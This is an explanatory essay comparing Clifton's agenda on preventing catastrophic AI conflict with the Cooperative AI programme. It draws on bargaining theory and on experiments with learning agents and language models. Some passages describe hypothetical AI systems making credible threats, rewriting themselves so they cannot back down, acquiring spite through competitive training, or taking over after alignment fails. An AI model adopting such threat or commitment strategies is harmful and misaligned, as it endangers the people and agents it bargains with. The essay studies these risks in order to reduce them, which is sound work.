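# Jesse Clifton's research agenda on AI conflict and the Cooperative AI programme

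## Two research programmes and the theory they share

Two research programmes on cooperation among artificial intelligence (AI) systems appeared within a year of each other. Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) listed research questions on how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton wrote the agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that tries to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering that would be large even compared with all the suffering one should expect in the future. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a new field, Cooperative AI, which would help humans and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Clifton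 starts from the damage that failures to agree could do, while Dafoe's group starts from the gains that agreement could bring. Both use largely the same theory, which consists of some elementary game theory and an account of war from political science.

Both texts existed in draft in 2019. Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and seven co-authors at the AI laboratory DeepMind date their first draft to August of that year. Sections of Clifton's agenda began to appear on online forums in December, and the complete version on CLR's site is dated January 2020. Dafoe's group built a workshop around the idea before publishing. A statement of aims went to possible co-organisers from June 2020, and the workshop, *Cooperative AI* (2020), which Graepel, Amodei and colleagues organised, took place on 12 December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.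 The public draft of "Open Problems" is dated 15 December. In May 2021 Dafoe, Bachrach and colleagues (2021) put the case to a wider scientific audience in *Cooperative AI*, a four-page commentary in *Nature*. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity with a $15 million commitment to fund research in the field, was announced the same month.

### Three games

Both texts use "game" to mean a situation in which each player chooses an action and the combination of choices determines what everyone receives. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Play may settle at an equilibrium even if the players dislike the outcome. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Many failures of cooperation are equilibria where a Pareto improvement exists but no player can bring it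 about alone.

The room for such improvements depends on how far the players' interests agree. Dafoe and colleagues arrange games along a spectrum from pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the others, to pure conflict, as in chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. In between are mixed-motive games, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. There are 144 distinct two-player, two-by-two games if one records only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually creates more room for cooperation, because some pair can then gain by working together, even if only against the third.

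Clifton gives payoffs for three classic games. The first number in each pair is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. The games are symmetric, so the table omits the case in which only the row player defects.

| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | 0, 2 | −3, 0 | −1, 1 |
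| Both defect | 1, 1 | −2, −2 | −10, −10 |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. This is a coordination problem, in which the parties agree on the best outcome but may fail to reach it. With Clifton's numbers, a hunter should go for the stag if the partner is more likely than not to do the same. Dafoe and colleagues use a harsher version in which a hunter needs to be about 55% sure. Talking helps, because if one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, both have good reason to follow through.

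Talking does not help players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because neither lacks information. The game is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates, yet each player's own reasoning leads to defection. A player who defects gets 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. So both defect and get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each. Clifton's example is an arms race, in which both countries would be better off disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds weapons. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does would help. Repeating the game indefinitely can also work, since a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later.

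In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and cooperating means swerving. In two of the game's equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives straight. Both drivers consider a crash the worst outcome, but each prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With Clifton's payoffs, each then drives straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred.

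Dafoe and colleagues present credible commitment as a way to avert disaster in Chicken. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe its maker will carry out. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other's only sensible choice is to swerve. Clifton adds that both drivers have the same reason to throw out the wheel, and to do it first. If they do it at the same moment, they are certain to crash.

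Clifton counts all three games as social dilemmas, following a definition by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. Mutual cooperation must give a player more than mutual defection, more than cooperating alone, and more than the average of exploiting and being exploited. (In Clifton's Chicken, mutual cooperation only equals that average.) Players must also have at least one of two incentives to defect. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and "fear" is what a player saves by defecting against a defector. The Stag Hunt has fear without greed, Chicken has greed without fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. This is a good reason to expect different remedies to work in each game. Reassurance that the other player will cooperate is enough in the Stag Hunt, but it doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a player still gains by defecting on a cooperator.

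### Why rational parties fight

Real disputes are more complicated than this, because states bargain for months, watch each other and hide what they know. Both texts take their theory of how such bargaining breaks down from "Rationalist explanations for war", a 1995 article in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments would ever fight, and from Robert Powell's 2006 reply.

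Replacing the letters in Clifton's worked example with numbers makes the puzzle easier to see. Two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each side 2. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 to the first country and 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 to the second. Together they can expect only 6 from a territory worth 10, because the war costs them 4. Any border that gives the first country land worth between 4 and 8 leaves both at least as well off as fighting would. War here is therefore a bargaining failure, a costly outcome that occurs even though every party would have preferred some available agreement.

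Fearon's first explanation is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose the first country believes it has a 90% chance of winning, and the second believes its own chance is 80%. They now expect 7 and 6 from war, and no division of 10 can give both that much. If they shared what they know, their estimates would agree. But a country that admits to weakness gets a worse border, so each has a motive to exaggerate its strength, and neither can trust what the other says.

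The second explanation, the inability to commit, applies even when both countries know everything. Suppose that the first country's chance of victory is 60% today but will fall to 10% next year, and that both countries care only about who holds the territory after that. Next year the second country could expect 7 from a war and would have no reason to leave its rival more than 3. The second country can promise today to leave more, but nothing will force it to keep the promise. War now is worth 4 to the first country, so it attacks. Dafoe and colleagues have this sort of case in mind when they write that peace among great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts of power.

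The third is indivisible stakes. The territory might be a holy city, half of which is worth nothing to either side. Then no border lies between 4 and 8, and it seems the countries must fight for the whole.

Powell answers that they could draw lots. In Clifton's version, the two countries have a war simulator that both trust, and the first country wins 60% of its runs. They agree to run it once and give the whole territory to whichever side wins. The first country can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the second 0.4 × 10 = 4, against 4 and 2 from real fighting, so each side saves the cost of the war. A government's attitude to risk doesn't change this, because war is also a lottery. The winner of a real war ends up with 8 and the loser with −2, while the winner of the draw gets 10 and the loser 0.

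If the first country loses the lottery, it holds nothing, and a real war would still be worth 4 to it. Unless something binds it to the result, it has reason to attack, and the second country, foreseeing this, has less reason to agree to the lottery. Indivisibility therefore explains the war only if the countries also cannot commit to the lottery or cannot agree on the odds. Clifton concludes that commitment problems and private information are the most plausible of Fearon's explanations. Dafoe and colleagues, citing Powell in a footnote, also note the view that indivisibility depends on a prior failure to commit.

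Much of the structure of both documents follows from that conclusion. Clifton devotes one section to credibility and the next to peaceful bargaining, including bargaining under incomplete information. Dafoe and colleagues list four capacities that cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The first two address failures of information. Institutions cover the norms and rules that supply the other three when the parties cannot manage alone. Graepel and colleagues invited Fearon to speak at the NeurIPS workshop, where he distinguished playing a given game well from designing a better one. Dafoe and colleagues credit him with the conjecture that designing a better game is harder and more important.

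The theory is about rational parties, and how well it applies to AI is an open question. Clifton acknowledges that an AI system produced by evolutionary training, or one in which humans make some of the decisions, may follow a mix of rules of thumb that no utility function captures. Clifton also extends the theory from war to extortion, which matters a good deal to CLR. Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener as well as the victim, so it is wasteful in the same way that war is, and the same two explanations might account for it.

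### Who cited whom

Although the two programmes share much of their theory, the dates make it unlikely that one grew out of the other. Dafoe's group had a draft four months before any of Clifton's text was public, and Clifton's agenda was complete almost a year before "Open Problems" came out.

Clifton knew Dafoe's earlier work. The agenda cites *AI Governance*, a research agenda that Dafoe wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018. Clifton writes that his interests overlap with it, especially with its part on the "technical landscape", which covers questions such as how rapid and broad AI progress will be. Clifton's reference list also includes two papers that Dafoe co-wrote, and machine-learning papers on social dilemmas by Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, who all later co-wrote "Open Problems".

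The reference list of "Open Problems", however, has no entry under Clifton. In a footnote on recent work in a similar spirit, Dafoe and colleagues mention a different agenda from the AI safety community that is partly about cooperation, Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Critch and Krueger examined twenty-nine directions of technical research for their bearing on the risk of human extinction, and sorted them by the number of human stakeholders and AI systems involved, from one of each to many of each. Their questions about cases with many of each come close to Clifton's. For instance, they ask when programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. Clifton's agenda, "Open Problems" and ARCHES all cite the same 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz on that subject.

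A missing citation is weak evidence that people did not know of each other's work. "Open Problems" does not cite even Dafoe's own 2018 agenda. Clifton thanks David Krueger for comments on drafts, yet ARCHES, which Krueger co-wrote a few months later, does not cite Clifton. The researchers belonged to a small circle. Dafoe gave editorial feedback on ARCHES, and Dafoe and colleagues thank Andrew Critch in turn. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah appears in the acknowledgements of all three documents. Graepel had written a 2018 paper on promoting cooperation among learning agents with Tobias Baumann, whom Clifton also thanks. The written record is consistent with two programmes that arose in parallel out of a shared literature, but it does not rule out that the researchers had talked.

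## The case for preventing conflict and the case for building cooperation

Clifton wants to prevent failures of cooperation, including destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that keep destroying value for a long time. Clifton points out that people using narrow but powerful AI tools could fail to cooperate just as badly as powerful AI agents with goals of their own, which were the focus of much AI safety work at the time.

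### What AI might change

Clifton's case starts with how much harm a failed bargain can do. That harm depends on what the parties can do to each other, so Clifton expects that it may grow massively with their capabilities.

Greater power could also make some wars less likely by making them more damaging. Clifton cites a result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay about two sides that know how much damage a war would do to them but not how strong the other side is. If either side can walk away and fight, a settlement that always keeps the peace exists only if war is damaging enough, because the settlement has to satisfy even the strongest opponent each side might be facing. The two overconfident countries in the earlier example expected 7 and 6 from a war over land worth 10. If the war had done 4 worth of damage to each of them instead of 2, they would have expected 5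 and 4, and a peaceful division would have existed. So the argument about losses shows how bad a conflict could be, but it is little help in estimating how often one would happen.

Clifton also expects AI to change three abilities that shape how parties deal with each other: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or building a successor, and modelling other agents. For example, suppose the target of a threat refuses to give in. Carrying out the threat would now hurt the threatener and gain nothing, so a rational threatener backs down, and a target who foresees this never gives in. People don't always behave this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair offers, even though this costs them money. AI systems lack evolved signals such as visible anger, which might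 make their threats and promises harder to believe. But an AI system might be able to rewrite itself so that it cannot back down, and prove to others that it has.

Agents that can read each other's programs may also find it easier to trust each other. In a model by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, each player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that can read the other player's program. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other program would then defect. Clifton notes that real machines differ from this model. If two robots play the game by pressing buttons, each may know what the other's program decides but not which button the other robot will press.

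### Five causes of conflict

After "Open Problems" appeared, Clifton wrote an overview of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on multi-agent systems. In it, he lists five reasons why intelligent agents might fight even when fighting leaves everyone worse off.

Two of these explanations for conflict, uncertainty and the inability to commit, are Fearon's. Uncertainty about strength or resolve can lead agents to fight because both are too confident, or because one wants to show how much it is willing to endure. Clifton illustrates the inability to commit with the Peloponnesian War, which historians have attributed to Sparta's need to attack before Athens grew stronger.

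The third cause is misreading what the other side has done. Cooperation in a repeated game often depends on punishing defectors, so a false alarm can set off real punishment. The Center on Long-Term Risk overview mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Harsh punishments make such mistakes more damaging. A player who follows the "grim trigger" strategy never cooperates again after seeing one defection. This gives both players a reason to cooperate if they see each other's moves perfectly. But if one of them has a 1% chance in each round of wrongly seeing a defection, cooperation has only about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred rounds. In the agenda, Clifton calls grim trigger extremely dangerous and suggests training AI systems to punish in more forgiving ways.

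The fourth cause is incompatible commitments, as when both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels. An AI system, or the people in charge of it, may want to commit to a threat before the other side does. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem "commitment races". Clifton is unsure whether transparency would help. A country that watches its rival closely may notice the rival building a doomsday device, but a driver has less reason to throw out the wheel if the other driver can't see it.

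Finally, an agent may not care about reaching an agreement, or may want to harm the other side. Some people have these preferences, which evolution may have favoured because they helped people punish others, show resolve or weaken competitors. Clifton suspects that some ways of training AI systems could create similar pressures, especially training in which many agents compete. Better bargaining methods would help little here, because the agents might not want to use them. They might not even regard the conflict as a failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) defines conflict as costly if all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one that occurred, and an agent that values the harm for its own sake may have no such preference.

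A wish to harm could result from a failure of alignment, that is, a failure to make AI systems want what their operators want. The other four causes can set even perfectly aligned systems against each other. For example, two governments might each have an AI negotiator that wants exactly what its government wants. Each government has weaknesses to hide and promises it may later want to break. Each may misread the other's actions, and each would like to commit first. The negotiators inherit all these problems because they share their governments' goals. Greater intelligence might not help either, since according to the Center on Long-Term Risk overview, uncertainty, inability to commit and misread actions can all lead to conflict in equilibrium, when every player is already choosing the best available strategy.

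### Why CLR gives conflict priority

Alignment may even give a threatener more targets. Someone threatening an AI delegate could target the delegate's resources or whatever its human overseer values most. Clifton thinks the latter might be much worse. If the overseer cares about preventing suffering, someone might threaten to cause a great deal of it.

Conflict could lead to s-risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides them into incidental s-risks, which are side effects of pursuing large-scale goals; agential s-risks, in which powerful beings cause harm on purpose; and natural s-risks, which no agent causes. The Center on Long-Term Risk believes that several agential s-risks are among the largest in expectation, and that making AI systems more cooperative is one of the most promising ways to reduce them.

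Clifton accepts that the case for preventing conflict is clearer for people who care most about preventing suffering. But he argues that others should care too, since conflict could wipe out humanity or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. He also thinks preventing catastrophic conflict alone should be easier than getting everything we want from AI. He is unsure, though, because general work on alignment might turn out to be the best way to prevent conflict, and getting misaligned systems to avoid conflict might be harder than aligning them.

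There are good reasons to do some of this work early rather than leave it all to future AI systems, although Clifton agrees that people with aligned, superhuman assistants would be in a much better position to do it. Alignment may fail before anyone has such assistants, and it would still matter that the misaligned systems avoid the worst outcomes. If alignment succeeds, the first aligned systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, possibly with very little time, and might lock in bad ways of bargaining. These reasons depend on catastrophic conflict being reasonably likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk overview assumes this without arguing for it in full, and Clifton acknowledges that some very smart people disagree.

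### What the agenda covers

The agenda begins with governance. Scholars of international relations have long debated which distributions of power are safest. Concentrating power in one actor could leave it with nobody to fight, but Clifton worries that trying to do so could feed an arms race. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas*, avoiding conflict depends on the design of all the AI systems involved, so one careful developer cannot solve the problem alone.

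In the agenda's discussion of peaceful bargaining, Clifton suggests a safer kind of commitment for games like Chicken. An agent threatens to attack unless the other side accepts a particular division of the prize, instead of demanding all of it. If both sides use the same rule to choose the division, and both expect to do better than in the original game, they will agree and neither will attack. The plan can fail if they use different rules. Another proposal is to deflect threats towards a harmless "surrogate goal".

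Other sections of the agenda cover experiments with current machine learning and humans who oversee or use AI systems. Researchers could train AI agents to maximise a formula that combines their payoffs, and to punish any agent that departs from the agreed plan. Humans may not bargain as the theory predicts, so Clifton also wants experiments on how people treat AI systems' threats and promises. He cites an experiment by the political scientist Kai Quek in which people playing a war game fought much more often when they had no way to enforce commitments.

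The agenda's last section is about decision theory and includes a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people must each answer C or D without talking to each other. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen people $2, and answering D gives the person answering $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D. But if all twenty reason alike and give the same answer, each gets $38 from C and only $5 from D. Philosophers disagree about whether a player should treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Clifton thinks how this is resolved could matter enormously if AI systems can cooperate in this way with vast numbers of distant agents they cannot contact. He admits that decision theory may be of limited use for understanding the AI systems people actually build.

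### The gains from cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues begin with examples from traffic and the COVID-19 pandemic. A self-driving car may need to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car might make room, but only if it can trust the first car to keep moving and not stay in its lane. Governments faced a similar problem on a much larger scale during the pandemic, which killed millions and is estimated to have cost tens of trillions of dollars. They could have gained a lot by sharing data and pooling supplies, but the crisis put each under pressure to break its agreements.

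Researchers in the field hope AI can help with problems like these, either as a cooperative agent or as a tool that helps people cooperate, such as a translator. Global problems won't be the field's first targets, but Dafoe and colleagues argue for starting early because cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, norms and institutions that are hard to change later. If developers deploy AI systems that cooperate badly, society may be stuck with the results.

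### Four capabilities

Understanding is the simplest of the four capabilities. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers who must each choose between problems C and D. The second researcher prefers C whatever the first does. The first is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If both choose C, each gets 1, the best outcome for both. If the first chooses C and the second chooses D, the first gets −0.1. With these payoffs, the first researcher should choose C only if the second is more than about 52% likely to choose it. If the first wrongly guesses that the second will choose D, they end up working apart, with payoffs of 0 and 0.5. To avoid this, the first researcher would only need to know that the second prefers C.

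In the Stag Hunt, the hunters already know what each other wants, but they still need to communicate. Communication works only if they share a language and the message arrives in time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and the American and Soviet governments later set up a hotline. AI agents that invent a language while training together usually produce one that lacks typical features of human language, so people may struggle to communicate with them.

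Communication can fail in Chicken because when one driver announces a plan to drive straight, the other can pretend not to hear or believe it. The drivers therefore need commitment. Throwing out the steering wheel commits a driver to a single action, whatever the other driver does. The conditional promise that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder to make because it requires committing to a more complex pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues give the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact as a real example of a conditional promise. Each US state that joins promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same.

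People often can't make such promises without an institution to support them. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dafoe and colleagues use, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. If an institution brings the players together repeatedly, they can play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. An institution could instead fine defectors. Any fine above 0.5 makes cooperating the better choice, whatever the other player does. Conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, also count as institutions.

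The four games make the capabilities look more separate than they are. Dafoe and colleagues note that problems of information and commitment often occur together, and that solving one can make up for leaving the other unsolved.

### Who is cooperating, and for whose benefit

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish Cooperative AI from alignment by contrasting "vertical" and "horizontal" coordination. Vertical coordination is between a person and an AI system that works for them, and the person's preferences take priority. Horizontal coordination is between several people or organisations whose preferences all count. An assistant that writes the emails its owner wants has solved the vertical problem. Two assistants scheduling a meeting between their owners face a horizontal problem, even if each is perfectly aligned with its owner.

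Clifton makes the same point in his argument about loyal AI systems. But Cooperative AI researchers take agents' basic preferences as given, so making sure that an AI system has no preference for harming others falls largely outside the field. CLR includes this in its work on conflict.

Researchers can also differ in whose welfare they try to improve. Those who take the individual's perspective try to help one agent achieve its goals among others, while those who take the planner's perspective try to improve the welfare of a whole population. Making a self-driving car better at merging is an example of the first, and setting congestion charges that reduce traffic for everyone is an example of the second. Dafoe and colleagues associate the individual's perspective mainly with understanding, communication and commitment, and the planner's mainly with institutions. Work from each perspective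 is useful to the other, since a planner needs to know what individuals want and an individual may need to see what would help the whole group.

### Had AI research neglected cooperation?

Many of the best-known successes of multi-agent AI were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are all games of pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues used citations to check whether research more broadly had the same emphasis. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to roughly sort papers into those about pure conflict, mixed motives and common interest. In papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

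This is decent evidence that machine learning paid more attention to pure conflict than neighbouring fields did. It is weaker evidence that machine learning neglected cooperation, since at least 85% of its multi-agent citations went to papers that the keywords did not classify as pure conflict. Researchers also had a good reason to study games of pure conflict, because in the two-player case they can efficiently compute a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Some of the methods are useful elsewhere too. Dafoe and colleagues mention an algorithm from poker research that later improved performance in mixed-motive games.

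### The two programmes compared

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the case for both agendas as ways to improve the long-term future depends on the view that conflict involving artificial general intelligence (AGI) could destroy a great deal of value. This fits Clifton's agenda better than it fits "Open Problems", which bases much of its case on more ordinary problems.

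| | Clifton | Dafoe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent catastrophic conflict | Help humans and machines improve their joint welfare |
| Typical problem | Two powerful systems make incompatible threats | Drivers or governments miss a gain they could share |
| Actors | Transformative AI systems and the people who use or oversee them | People, machines and organisations, in any combination |
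| Time horizon | The arrival of transformative AI, at an uncertain date | From technology already close to use to long-term global problems |
| Methods | Game theory, decision theory, international relations, and experiments with people and AI | Multi-agent machine learning, design of institutions and tools, and work with the social and natural sciences |

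## Where the two programmes disagree, and what the evidence shows

Someone who fears a catastrophic war and someone who hopes for easier trade may both want research on AI systems that negotiate well. So Clifton's aims change what researchers should do only if some problems matter much more for preventing the worst outcomes than for cooperation in general.

### Does a focus on suffering change the priorities?

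Since Clifton's case for preventing conflict doesn't rest only on suffering, people with different values could support much the same work on bargaining. Their priorities are most likely to differ if alignment fails. Suppose researchers can stop a misaligned AI from carrying out cruel threats, but can't stop it from taking over. That would matter little to someone who mainly wants humanity to flourish, because that future would already be lost, but it may matter a great deal to someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk overview, Clifton wrote that there was very little technical work outside CLR on preventing this kind of misalignment, and he expected that to continue.

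His claim that preventing only the worst outcomes should be easier than getting everything we want from AI is partly a matter of logic, since any plan that achieves everything we want also prevents catastrophic conflict. This doesn't settle his doubts about whether to aim at conflict directly or whether misaligned systems can be influenced at all. He still favours trying, partly because so few people have worked on catastrophic conflict that there could be a lot to learn from the attempt.

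One consequence is more attention to what AI systems want. Agents that badly want an agreement may work out good bargaining methods on their own. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that spite makes every other cause of conflict worse, because it leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. In the earlier territorial dispute, any border that gave the first country land worth between 4 and 8 was at least as good as war for both countries. If each country values a loss of 1 to its rival as much as a gain of 0.5 to itself, that range shrinks to between about 5.3 and 6.7. If each values its rival's loss as much as its own gain, both will accept only a border that gives the first country exactly 6, so a small mistake about military strength could start a war.

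The competitive training that worries Clifton could produce spite. If developers select agents by how they rank against opponents, an agent benefits from giving up one point to make its rival lose three. Researchers could test this by training some agents on their rank and others on their own score, then pairing both with unfamiliar agents in new games. If the spite carries over and ordinary alignment training fails to remove it, people focused on suffering have a distinct technical problem to work on. If ordinary training does remove it, the difference in values matters less for the choice of research, although no experiment can settle how much weight suffering deserves.

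### When two fair outcomes compete

In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is clear what cooperating means, but in other situations there are often several ways to cooperate, and each party prefers a different one. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that this is a separate problem, which the usual experiments miss. Dafoe and Clifton are both co-authors, so researchers in both programmes at least agree that the problem is worth studying.

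Their main example is Bach or Stravinsky, also known as the Battle of the Sexes. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In the symmetric version, if they go to the same concert, the friend who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. They can choose by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. Every impartial standard of fairness recommends the toss.

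In the asymmetric version, Bach pays 4 and 1 while Stravinsky pays 2 and 2.

| Outcome | First player | Second player | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow a fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants the largest total payoff chooses Bach, while someone who cares most about the worse-off player chooses Stravinsky. Someone who follows the mathematician John Nash and maximises the product of the payoffs tosses the coin. All three standards are impartial, because none depends on which player is which. Suppose two companies train AI negotiators separately. The first player's company tells its system to maximise the total, and the second player's company tells its system to protect the worse-off player. The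 systems go to different concerts every time and get nothing. Neither system is cheating, and both players would be better off if they went to the same concert, whichever it was. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. Some demands are still unreasonable. For example, no impartial standard would choose payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10.

They tested the idea with two learning algorithms. An agent using LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness") accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other agent learns. An agent using approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns one strategy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and another that punishes defectors. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, and two coin-collecting games on a grid. In the original Coin Game, a player gains 1 point for taking any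 coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. In the new version, some coins require both players to step on them together. Always taking these shared coins gives the highest total but benefits one player more, while a more equal arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a coin alone.

The researchers compared agents trained together with agents trained separately and then paired. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the original Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones. The table below shows the scores for separately trained tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game. A score of 1 means the outcome was ideal by at least one of the standards, and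 0 means cooperation failed completely. Rows show one player's standard and columns the other's.

| | Highest total | Less inequality | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two fairness standards produced a score of 0.12 with one assignment to the players and 0.92 when the players swapped standards. Each player probably followed the standard that favoured itself in the low-scoring pairing and the one that favoured its partner in the high-scoring pairing. If so, different ideas of fairness are mainly dangerous when they match self-interest, as they often do among people.

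The agents marked "either" use the remedy that Stastny and colleagues propose. Each agent starts with one standard. If it sees that its partner is following another acceptable standard, it chooses again at random from its list. It punishes only real defection. In Bach or Stravinsky, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common.

Flexible agents are easy to exploit. A second player who accepts either concert will end up at Bach with a payoff of 1 if the first player insists on it, so each player has a reason to be stubborn. Stastny and colleagues prove that no design can entirely remove this problem. Suppose the first player's strategy is part of an equilibrium at Bach and the second player's is part of an equilibrium at Stravinsky. The first player can't average more than 2 a round against this opponent, or Stravinsky would not be an equilibrium. By the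 same reasoning, the second player can't average more than 1. Any strategy that does better against a wider range of partners must let someone exploit it.

Some of these failures were built into the experiment, because the researchers gave the tit-for-tat agents clashing standards. The LOLA results are stronger evidence, because nobody gave those agents a standard, yet in Bach or Stravinsky separate training runs settled on different concerts. But in the new coin game, most LOLA agents settled on fairly equal outcomes, and the differences between them caused little extra failure. The experiments also let agents know each other's payoffs, which real negotiators have good reason to hide.

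### Bargaining between language models

Large language models might avoid this problem because they learn from much of the same human writing and may pick up the same habits. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In one of them, the Nash demand game, two players each ask for a share of a sum and get it only if their demands fit together. When models played each other in bargaining games, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, so a typical pair could have agreed. But an equal split is the obvious answer when the players' positions are the same.

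Battle of the Sexes is harder. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), language models playing it repeatedly became better at choosing the same option over time, but coordinated much less when their instructions gave them selfish personalities. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), communication consistently helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but models coordinated less in Battle of the Sexes when they could talk, perhaps because they argued for their own preferred option. This is only modest evidence that communication can reduce coordination, because the researchers ran fewer trials of this game and the results varied a lot between models and languages.

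Inequality between the players also seems to matter, as Stastny and colleagues would predict. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), models played a game in which the sum of their actions set a price. They held back for each other's benefit when they valued the good about equally, but switched abruptly to playing for themselves when the gap in valuations was large. Cooperation broke down under inequality here, though the breakdown was not clearly a clash between two ideas of fairness.

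*Sharing the Road* (2026) comes closer to such a clash. In 135 trials, language models bargained over road space for self-driving and human-driven vehicles. Telling them to be fair tended to make agreement easier, but some negotiations still ended in deadlock. When only one side was told to be fair, the effect depended on which side. Models that knew more about traffic safety could also take fairness to mean making room for different safety needs, instead of simply giving up space. Two agents with the same instruction to be fair could therefore make incompatible demands.

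In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while agents that calculated their best response from probabilities often refused. A model that accepts most offers will rarely cause a breakdown, but its owner may get a poor deal. If owners respond by training tougher negotiators, the problem that Stastny and colleagues describe could become more common.

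Their result seems to hold only partly for language models. Shared habits help in symmetric games, but problems appear when positions are unequal or instructions lead the models to behave differently. Shared habits may also be weaker between models from different developers. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), models chose from a list and tried to match another player's choice without talking. Models from the same family matched much more often than mixed groups. These experiments mostly vary how selfish the players are or what they know. A more direct test would give two developers' models different standards of fairness in the asymmetric concert game, let them talk, and record which one gives way.

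### Does more cooperative ability help on balance?

Dafoe and colleagues accept that the abilities that help AI systems cooperate may also help them threaten and deceive. Understanding someone reveals their weaknesses, a skilled communicator can lie convincingly, and commitment makes threats credible as well as promises. Better cooperation inside a group can also hurt outsiders, as when firms collude to raise prices. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which is that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to do more good than harm.

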